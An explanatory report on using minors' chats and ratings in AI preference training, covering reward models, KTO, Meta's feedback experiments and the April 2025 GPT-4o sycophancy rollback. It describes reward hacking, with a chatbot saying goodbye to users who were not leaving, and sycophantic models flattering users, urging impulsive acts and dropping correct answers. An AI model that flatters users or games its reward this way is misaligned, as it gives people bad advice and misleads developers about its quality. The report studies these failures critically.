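# Should minors' conversations and ratings be used in the preference training of general AI models?

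## How conversations and ratings train a model

Preference training is a late stage in building an AI chatbot's model, the program that produces its text one word at a time. The developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers that people or automated judges rate higher. By this stage, the model has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, and the developer has usually trained it to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Some of the chats and ratings used in these stages come from minors (people under 18). The result is often a general model, one that serves users of all ages.

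Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that a friend has stopped answering her messages. The chatbot suggests that she wait a few days and then ask, without accusing anyone, whether something is wrong. She likes the advice and presses the thumbs-up button. Companies handle her rating differently, but published accounts describe most of what happens to it.

Rating an answer can increase the data a company may use for training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. If a 15-year-old girl rates an answer about her friend, the stored conversation includes everything she wrote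 about that friend. Removing the ID protects her privacy, but it also removes the easiest way to tell that she is a minor. A developer that wanted to treat minors' ratings differently would have to label them before removing the ID.

Companies collect far more conversations than they can train on, so they select a subset. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first filters the conversations for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. It then samples the rest so that, for example, no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% are opening exchanges. The paper also lists language, region and conversation length as sampling criteria, but not the user's age.

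### From ratings to scores

What survives selection can help to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Developers need one because people could not rate every answer that a chatbot produces during training. The usual recipe starts from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same message, A and B, and picks one. The reward model assigns each answer a number, rA and rB, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between them into a probability:

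P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose answer A advises the girl to ask her friend what is wrong and scores 2, while answer B advises her to block the friend and scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. A rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31 and one who picks B adds 1.31, so a surprising choice moves the scores further than an expected one.

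In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then answers stored messages, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard objective as the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could produce ungrammatical text that still scores well.

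By this stage the girl's rating is part of the data that shaped the reward model's parameters. When an adult asks about a quarrel with a colleague, the answer comes from a model that her rating, among a great many others, helped to adjust. A single rating has almost no effect, but a habit that many young raters share, such as favouring answers that take the user's side, could influence the model's answers. The reward scores would not show that the habit came from adolescents.

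### Learning from a single thumb

The girl approved of a single answer without comparing it to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes most feedback in practice as unpaired in this way, and developers have at least two methods for using unpaired feedback.

One way to use single ratings is to train the reward model as a classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a thumbs-up. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy this loses. They took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Ratings from real chats are harder to interpret, because a thumbs-up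 at the end of a long conversation may refer to the last answer, an earlier one, or the user's relief at having talked.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation does without a separate reward model. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. For each rated answer, the method computes r, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the starting model. It subtracts a baseline z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. With s(x) standing for 1/(1 + exp(-x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the value that training tries to maximise is:

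- for a thumbs-up, λ₁ × s(β(r - z))
- for a thumbs-down, λ₂ × s(β(z - r))

Training therefore makes approved answers more probable relative to the baseline and rejected answers less probable. The two λ settings let a developer weight praise and complaints differently (Ethayarajh and colleagues set both to 1 by default), and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Because the curve flattens at both ends, a rating that conflicts sharply with what the model already does has very little effect. This helps when someone has pressed the wrong button, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also mean ignoring judgments that are sound but hard to learn.

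"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes a way to train a model on single answers that are each marked good or bad. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way beat a leading method that needs pairs of answers, even after up to 90% of the approved answers were discarded. Developers can therefore technically train on ratings of single answers as well as on comparisons, whatever the users' age.

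### Other signals and other judges

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgment. Implicit feedback is what the developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, leaving, or continuing to chat. The girl supplies it even if she never rates an answer. Nie and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of an answer.

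Conversations with AI models contain a lot of feedback from users, and it is more often negative than positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% tried a request again with some feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise. The paper's method has the model rewrite its answer in response to the complaint, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. *WildReward* (2026) applied a narrower test to 10,000 exchanges from the same collection and found that about 82% of follow-up messages expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative messages were complaints about correct refusals. Training on such feedback has had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content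 of users' implicit feedback improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Developers also recruit annotators to assess answers, giving them guidelines and often having them compare two answers side by side. Users, by contrast, rate in passing and have a stake in the conversation. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. Nie and colleagues still used annotators' preferences as their main reward because they could control the quality of that data, while users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

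Annotators' judgments are noisy too. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. When they tested reward models against one randomly chosen verdict per pair, training on unanimous verdicts appeared not to help, with accuracy at 59.0% before and after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, however, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A single judgment is weak evidence whoever gives it, and a 15-year-old's rating should not be held to a standard that trained adults fail to meet. But a developer can ask annotators their age when recruiting them, while for a user it may have only the age on the account or an estimate.

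### Four uses of the same conversation

The girl's chat can enter development in four ways, and the objections to using it are not the same for each.

A developer can use conversations as text for a model to imitate. In Meta's process, models produce several answers to a real user's message, and the reward model picks the best. If its score is high enough, the message and answer become a training example. That example can include the girl's words and the friend's details regardless of what she thought of the original answer. The issue is privacy and consent, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that children cannot legally consent to such training.

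Conversations can also serve as prompts. The developer keeps the girl's message, discards the old answer, has a new version of the model respond, and scores the response with a reward model built from other people's judgments. Training then reflects her situation but not her taste. The choice of prompts has measurable effects. When Nie and colleagues replaced messages from older traffic with messages from the latest model's traffic, their measure of active users' engagement rose by 10.6%. Removing minors' messages gives the model less training on the problems young people bring, even though the model may still talk with young people. If the developer keeps the messages, annotators may read them. Meta, for example, shows annotators full conversation histories from live traffic after applying its privacy filters.

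When ratings are used as reward, the girl's approval helps define a good answer. Privacy safeguards do not settle whether it should. That depends on whether people her age tend to approve of good advice, and whether they do so more or less reliably than the adults whose ratings would otherwise be used.

Companies can also use ratings to test a new version of a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and their patterns of use. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to a new version and 10% to the current one for a week. A minor's rating in such a test is not added to the training data, but it helps decide which model everyone receives. A company could therefore truthfully state that it does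 not train on minors' chats while still using their ratings to decide whether to launch a model.

### What developers have published

Han and colleagues at Meta give the most detailed public account of using live users' ratings as a reward signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on an answer and choose a heart, called a Love reaction. Han and colleagues call this feedback implicit, although users give it deliberately. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had simply read it and not reacted.

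They then combined this model with two others built from annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). They compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million messages for each.

| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
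| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the answer. Users tend to give hearts as a conversation ends, and the most heavily optimised version began saying goodbye when users were not leaving. It also became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the group that includes the girl's question. Han and colleagues do not report users' ages, so we don't know how much of this increase came from minors.

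Nie and colleagues, working on Meta's AI characters, decided not to use users' reactions directly as a reward. They found that people often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to undervalue the question. This is a serious problem for advice about a friendship, where the better reply is often to ask what happened. People also tend to click at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are more common. The team used its predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting only as extra scores when choosing examples for the model to imitate.

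Companies disclose much less about the models they sell. OpenAI says its reward signals take into account correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer, among other things. It also says that the relative weight of these factors shapes the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights. European law now requires a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers "No" to whether interactions with that model were used to train it, and "Yes" for interactions with other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex. The summary does not give the amount of this data or the users' ages, and it does not separate chats from ratings. The official template requires more detail for some sources than for others, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says is to protect trade secrets.

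Privacy policies provide little of the missing information. King and colleagues read the policies of six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that only Anthropic's and Google's clearly named user feedback as a source of training data. Four of the six companies appeared to train on minors' chats. None of these documents shows what share of the reward comes from users, or from users under 18. The closest figures are Han and colleagues' weights of 0.1 and 0.3, but these describe an experiment, and because each reward model had its own set of prompts, they can't be converted into a percentage of the finished model's behaviour.

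Whether companies should "train on minors' data" is too vague a question to answer. The data may be the words of a conversation, a deliberate rating, or a signal inferred from behaviour. The user may be a 17-year-old or a child under 13, for whom American law has separate rules. The developer may use the material as examples to imitate, as prompts, as reward or as a test. For adults who use the same general model, the most precise question is whether the ratings and behaviour of 13- to 17-year-olds should count as reward or as evidence for launching a new version. For the young people themselves, including any child under 13 who gains access, the first question is whether the company should keep their conversations for training at all.

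## What user ratings did to GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the situation calls for correction or caution. OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as part of the reward in training and as evidence that the new version was ready to launch. If users' ratings made the model worse, the next question is whether ratings from any group of users would do the same or whether younger users' ratings add to the problem.

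### The update and its withdrawal

For each major update of GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this kind of signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But on 2 May the company said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

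A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer scores each answer as

total = w × primary score + (1 - w) × rating score

and a 15-year-old asks why a friend has stopped answering her messages. A candid answer, which asks whether she might have said something hurtful, gets 0.8 on the primary score and 0.5 on the rating score. A flattering answer, which assures her that she did nothing wrong, gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.9, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With w at 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when w falls below two thirds, although neither answer has changed and nobody's opinion of them has either. These numbers are invented.

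The candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

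The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on user approval. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained on their approval will also do well when other users test it.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

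OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. In the second, it said that before launching a model it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and let personality or reliability problems block the launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early phase for users to give direct feedback. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

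### What OpenAI's diagnosis leaves open

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and named several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, which would isolate the effect of the ratings.

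GPT-4o also seems to have been very agreeable before this update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put 3,027 requests for personal advice to a range of models, including the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among the answers that took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do, GPT-4o endorsed it 91% of the time. Human advisers, mostly Reddit users and professional columnists, did so 39% of the time. The thumbs signal added in April therefore can't be the only source of the problem. But earlier versions may also have learned from thumbs, since OpenAI's first post describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

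OpenAI didn't disclose the ages of the people whose ratings it used, and its posts don't show what share of the ratings came from minors or whether minors favoured agreeable answers more than adults did. The incident is therefore weak evidence for excluding young people's ratings. Minors may have made the problem worse, or adults' ratings may have been enough to cause it. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether a small group of raters can do much damage, using simulated users, 2% of whom were easily swayed. It is also possible to check whether adults' ratings reward sycophancy.

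### The case that ratings teach flattery

Researchers were studying whether human feedback makes models sycophantic before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. For instance, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked there for the cause.

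"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid annotators chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and the annotators also favoured truthful answers.

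In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to each. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human annotators also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

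These annotators did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their judgments more reliable. This suggests that people would be less reliable when rating replies to their own mistaken beliefs. In ChatGPT, the user who holds the belief is also the one who gives the reply a thumbs-up.

Training on such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. When the team instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds they measured declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

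### Agreement that the user deserves

A model should agree with a user who says something true. Counting how often people prefer agreeable answers therefore overstates sycophancy unless the count separates sound claims from unsound ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues dated 14 October 2026, separates them.

They used three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers from different models; and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader first gave each claim in the user's message a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). The grader processed 41,783 examples across the three datasets. The main measure is the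 share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
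| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |
| Gap in unwarranted agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in unwarranted pushback | -2.5 | -4.1 | -0.7 |

Overall, people modestly preferred the more agreeable answer. Excluding ties, they chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was reasonable, because it was often strong where the user was right.

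The last two rows of the table count only answers that the grader thought wrongly agreed or wrongly objected. Preferred answers were slightly more likely to agree when they shouldn't have. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, and in Chatbot Arena this difference was twice as large as the first. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a dislike of unfair correction, and a developer who ignored all ratings would lose that information.

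The exception is moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's insistence that a former friend deserves to have her private messages published. Bad advice in these conversations can damage a friendship. The gap for such claims was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but -2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that people's ratings teach models to flatter, but their measurements have limits. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of test items, but different AI graders agreed only moderately with one another. All of them still found positive gaps in all three datasets. The researchers also did not train a model on the choices, so they don't know how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

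A small bias in the reward can grow during training. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose written criteria emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and, for comparison, with criteria that favoured the opposite. The first kind of judge produced more unwarranted agreement than the second, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, and no human ratings entered the reward, so the experiment shows that training can enlarge a bias but not how much it would enlarge one in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

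The same study supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. For GPT-4o, it rose from about 28% to about 46%. The users were synthetic and their profiles unusually clear, so real memories probably have a smaller effect. Still, a model trained without any minors' ratings could be sycophantic because of the information about the user in its prompt.

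### How the question shapes the rating

Raters had a different role in each of the three datasets. In HH-RLHF, annotators picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, people voted on answers to their own messages. Community Alignment recruited people from several countries to study differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may have led annotators to judge more carefully than someone who just picks a favourite.

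The difference of almost 26 points on invalid moral claims can't all be attributed to how the choices were collected, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seemed defensive or wanted validation. Community Alignment has far more conversations about how users see themselves, and its answers tied much more often, so any preference was less likely to show. The pattern also varies within Community Alignment, where the gap among American annotators was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and -14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves.

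The rater's frame of mind seems to matter, though. In Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid claim but had invited criticism, the gap was -3.5 points, so voters leaned towards the answer that challenged them. The potential harm from wrongly agreeing had no consistent effect. As it rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

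Like Chatbot Arena voters, ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own messages, often about their own lives. Their ratings may be even more likely than Arena votes to reward agreement, because they usually see only one answer. A 15-year-old who is told she did nothing wrong, for example, has no more candid answer to compare it with.

This matters for any claim about young raters. If a developer found that teenagers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded more flattery than the choices of trained adult annotators, the difference might come from the rating method rather than the teenagers' age. The right comparison is with adults using the same buttons. The finding also suggests that a developer worried about teenagers' ratings could ask for their judgment in a different way before deciding to exclude it.

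### How adults rate sycophantic answers

For a long time, sycophancy researchers mostly measured models rather than people's reactions to them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common methods in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and found that none explicitly measured how people perceive a sycophantic answer. Several experiments have since done so.

In one such study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans whose mean age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had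 instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But by their own account, it made them more certain that they were right in the conflict and less willing to apologise or make amends. A developer looking only at the ratings would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot despite these harms.

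However, the study compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that had to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the person had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their results show that adults prefer a chatbot that sides with them to one that condemns them, but not that they prefer flattery to fair advice.

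*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) later compared four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no special instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others used one to improve an email. When simulated users pressed for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

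The sycophantic versions' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference, but they should have detected a strong preference for flattery.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used a finer scale, with replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants' quality ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. In most conditions, participants also found the most flattering replies less warm.

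Together, these experiments suggest that adults mark down disagreement more than they reward flattery. That makes the GPT-4o update harder to explain, since so much flattery should have put users off. Training may have gone beyond the range of answers that people had rated. If most of the rated answers range from critical to supportive, a reward model can learn that more support is always better, and reinforcement learning will then make the chatbot more supportive than people would like. Meta's experiment with Love reactions went wrong in a similar way, when the chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. OpenAI has not reported whether this happened with GPT-4o, and its A/B testers did like the new version, at least during a short trial.

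### Does age make a difference among adults?

The preprint by Cheng and colleagues has enough statistical detail to check for age effects in two of its three experiments, whose participants had mean ages of 37.9 and 35.6. Age did not significantly predict how highly people rated the replies. In the live chats, the estimated rating fell by 0.005 points per year of age, or a tenth of a point over 20 years.

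A more relevant test is whether younger adults gave sycophantic replies a larger bonus than older adults did. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the bonus seemed larger among younger adults on two measures, trust in the AI's morals and willingness to use it again. On willingness to use it again, the bonus was about 0.023 points larger for each year younger a participant was, which would come to almost half a point over 20 years. But the researchers tested many traits, which makes some chance findings likely, and neither result remained significant after the standard correction. The live chats did not show a similar pattern. The journal article likewise reports that no personal trait significantly changed how much people favoured the sycophantic replies.

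These results may not hold for 15-year-olds, because only adults rated the replies. One of the imagined disputes involved a 15-year-old girl who had told her mother's family that her aunt was the one who had really raised her, but the raters were adults imagining themselves in her place. The most useful study of adolescents' own preferences would have adolescents and adults rate the same replies on the same scale, to test whether being told they are right raises adolescents' ratings by more than the half point it added to adults' ratings.

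## How much weight young users carry

No AI company appears to publish the ages of the people whose ratings it uses, so outsiders can't tell how much minors' ratings influence a general model. Usage studies and surveys allow a rough guess at minors' share of users, but their share of ratings could be much smaller or larger. Even if minors give few ratings overall, those ratings could still determine which answers the model learns to give on some subjects.

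### The ages of users

The best data on ChatGPT come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. Among users who had given their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

The samples of messages left out people who had given an age under 18 or opted out of training, as well as logged-out users, deleted conversations and closed accounts. Excluding people who opted out makes the data more like what OpenAI can train on, but the samples also lack declared minors, the group this report is about. The study relied on the ages people entered at registration, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count among the 18- to 25-year-olds.

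Age limits don't keep all children out. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. The figures come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, in which 47% of the teenagers and 26% of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly.

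The most useful surveys for comparing minors with adults are two by the Pew Research Center, which asked both groups similar questions. The first surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports how many of them use chatbots, and The Star's *Survey* (2025) gives the exact shares for frequent use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what they use chatbots for. The adult figures come from the second survey, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which covered 5,119 people about five months later.

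| Age | 13–17 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 64% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 28% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them several times a day or more | 16% | 21% | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| Have used them for emotional support or advice | 12% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

Teenagers are about as likely as adults under 50 to use chatbots, but somewhat less likely to use them often. The United States has roughly twelve adults for every person aged 13 to 17, so at these rates of use teenagers would make up about 9% of the Americans over 12 who use a chatbot daily, and about 8% of those who use one several times a day. This is a rough estimate for one country and leaves out younger children.

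*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an international Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. That age range includes minors and adults, so the overall result doesn't show how much of this use comes from minors.

### From users to ratings

A group's share of users can differ from its share of messages. In Pew's survey, Americans under 30 were no more likely than those in their thirties and forties to use a chatbot daily. But on ChatGPT, 18- to 25-year-olds sent nearly half of the messages from people who gave their age. The difference may be partly because ChatGPT's users worldwide are younger than Americans who use chatbots, or because young people are more willing to state their age. Young people may also send more messages each.

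Teenagers' share of ratings can differ from their share of users or messages, so the same group could have a large say in a model's training or almost none. Suppose a chatbot has 90 adult users who each send 100 messages a month and 10 teenage users who each send 200. Teenagers are then 10% of users but send about 18% of messages. If adults rate 1 answer in 100 and teenagers rate 3 in 100, the adults give 90 ratings and the teenagers give 60, which is 40% of the total. If teenagers instead rate 1 answer in 400, they give 5 ratings, or about 5% of the total.

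Users choose which answers to rate. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on learning an individual's preferences from feedback, treats satisfaction as something developers can't observe. They see only what users choose to do about an answer. In Meta's experiment, users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. When ratings are that rare, a small difference in how readily two groups rate answers can matter more than a large difference in the groups' sizes.

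The subject of a conversation probably affects who rates, too. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. The ratio of good exchanges to bad ones was more than 7 in conversations they labelled self-expression, which covers small talk, relationships and role-play. It was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Only 1.9% of messages in the study were about relationships and personal reflection, but if people press the thumbs-up button in a similar pattern, personal chats will make up a larger share of the praise than of the messages.

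It isn't clear how much of this personal use comes from minors. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. But NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most kids use them for homework help and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. The difference may come from how the researchers worded their questions or whom they asked.

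A few heavy users can also dominate a group's ratings. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 6% of the teenagers in its survey who use chatbots do so "almost constantly". Suppose that, out of 100 teenage users, 6 heavy users rate 50 answers a month each and the other 94 rate one each. The 6 heavy users then supply 300 of the 394 ratings, or 76%. A developer's analysis of what teenagers like, if based on these ratings, would mostly reflect the preferences of those 6.

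Chatterji and colleagues used one sample that represented users in proportion to how much they wrote and another that included no more than six messages from each person. A developer could similarly limit how many ratings it uses from each person.

### When a minority decides which answer wins

How many ratings would minors have to give to change an outcome? Take an invented case in which 45% of adults and 80% of minors prefer answer A to answer B. If minors cast a share m of the ratings, the pooled share for A is:

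0.45 × (1 - m) + 0.80 × m = 0.45 + 0.35m

Suppose 45% of adults and 80% of minors prefer response A to response B. A wins a majority of all ratings once minors supply more than one seventh of them, or about 14.3%. Minors can change the result with a minority of the ratings because adults are closely divided and minors are not. If only 30% of adults preferred A, minors would have to supply more than 40% of the ratings.

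If American teenagers' share of ratings matched their estimated 8% or 9% share of frequent users, they would supply less than one seventh of all ratings. In this example, a developer could reasonably conclude from the overall numbers that minors' ratings do not change the winner.

However, that conclusion depends on pooling ratings from every subject. In a second invented example with the same preferences, minors give 5% of all ratings, and A loses overall with 46.75%. But they give 60% of the ratings on prompts about school friendships, where A wins with 66%.

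| Invented example | Minors' share of ratings | Share preferring A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 5% | 46.75% | B |
| School friendships | 60% | 66% | A |

Minors can give 5% of all ratings and still give 60% of those about school friendships. If 1% of all ratings concern school friendships, minors' ratings on the subject make up 0.6% of the total, or 12% of the ratings minors give. That share is plausible for people who spend their days at school.

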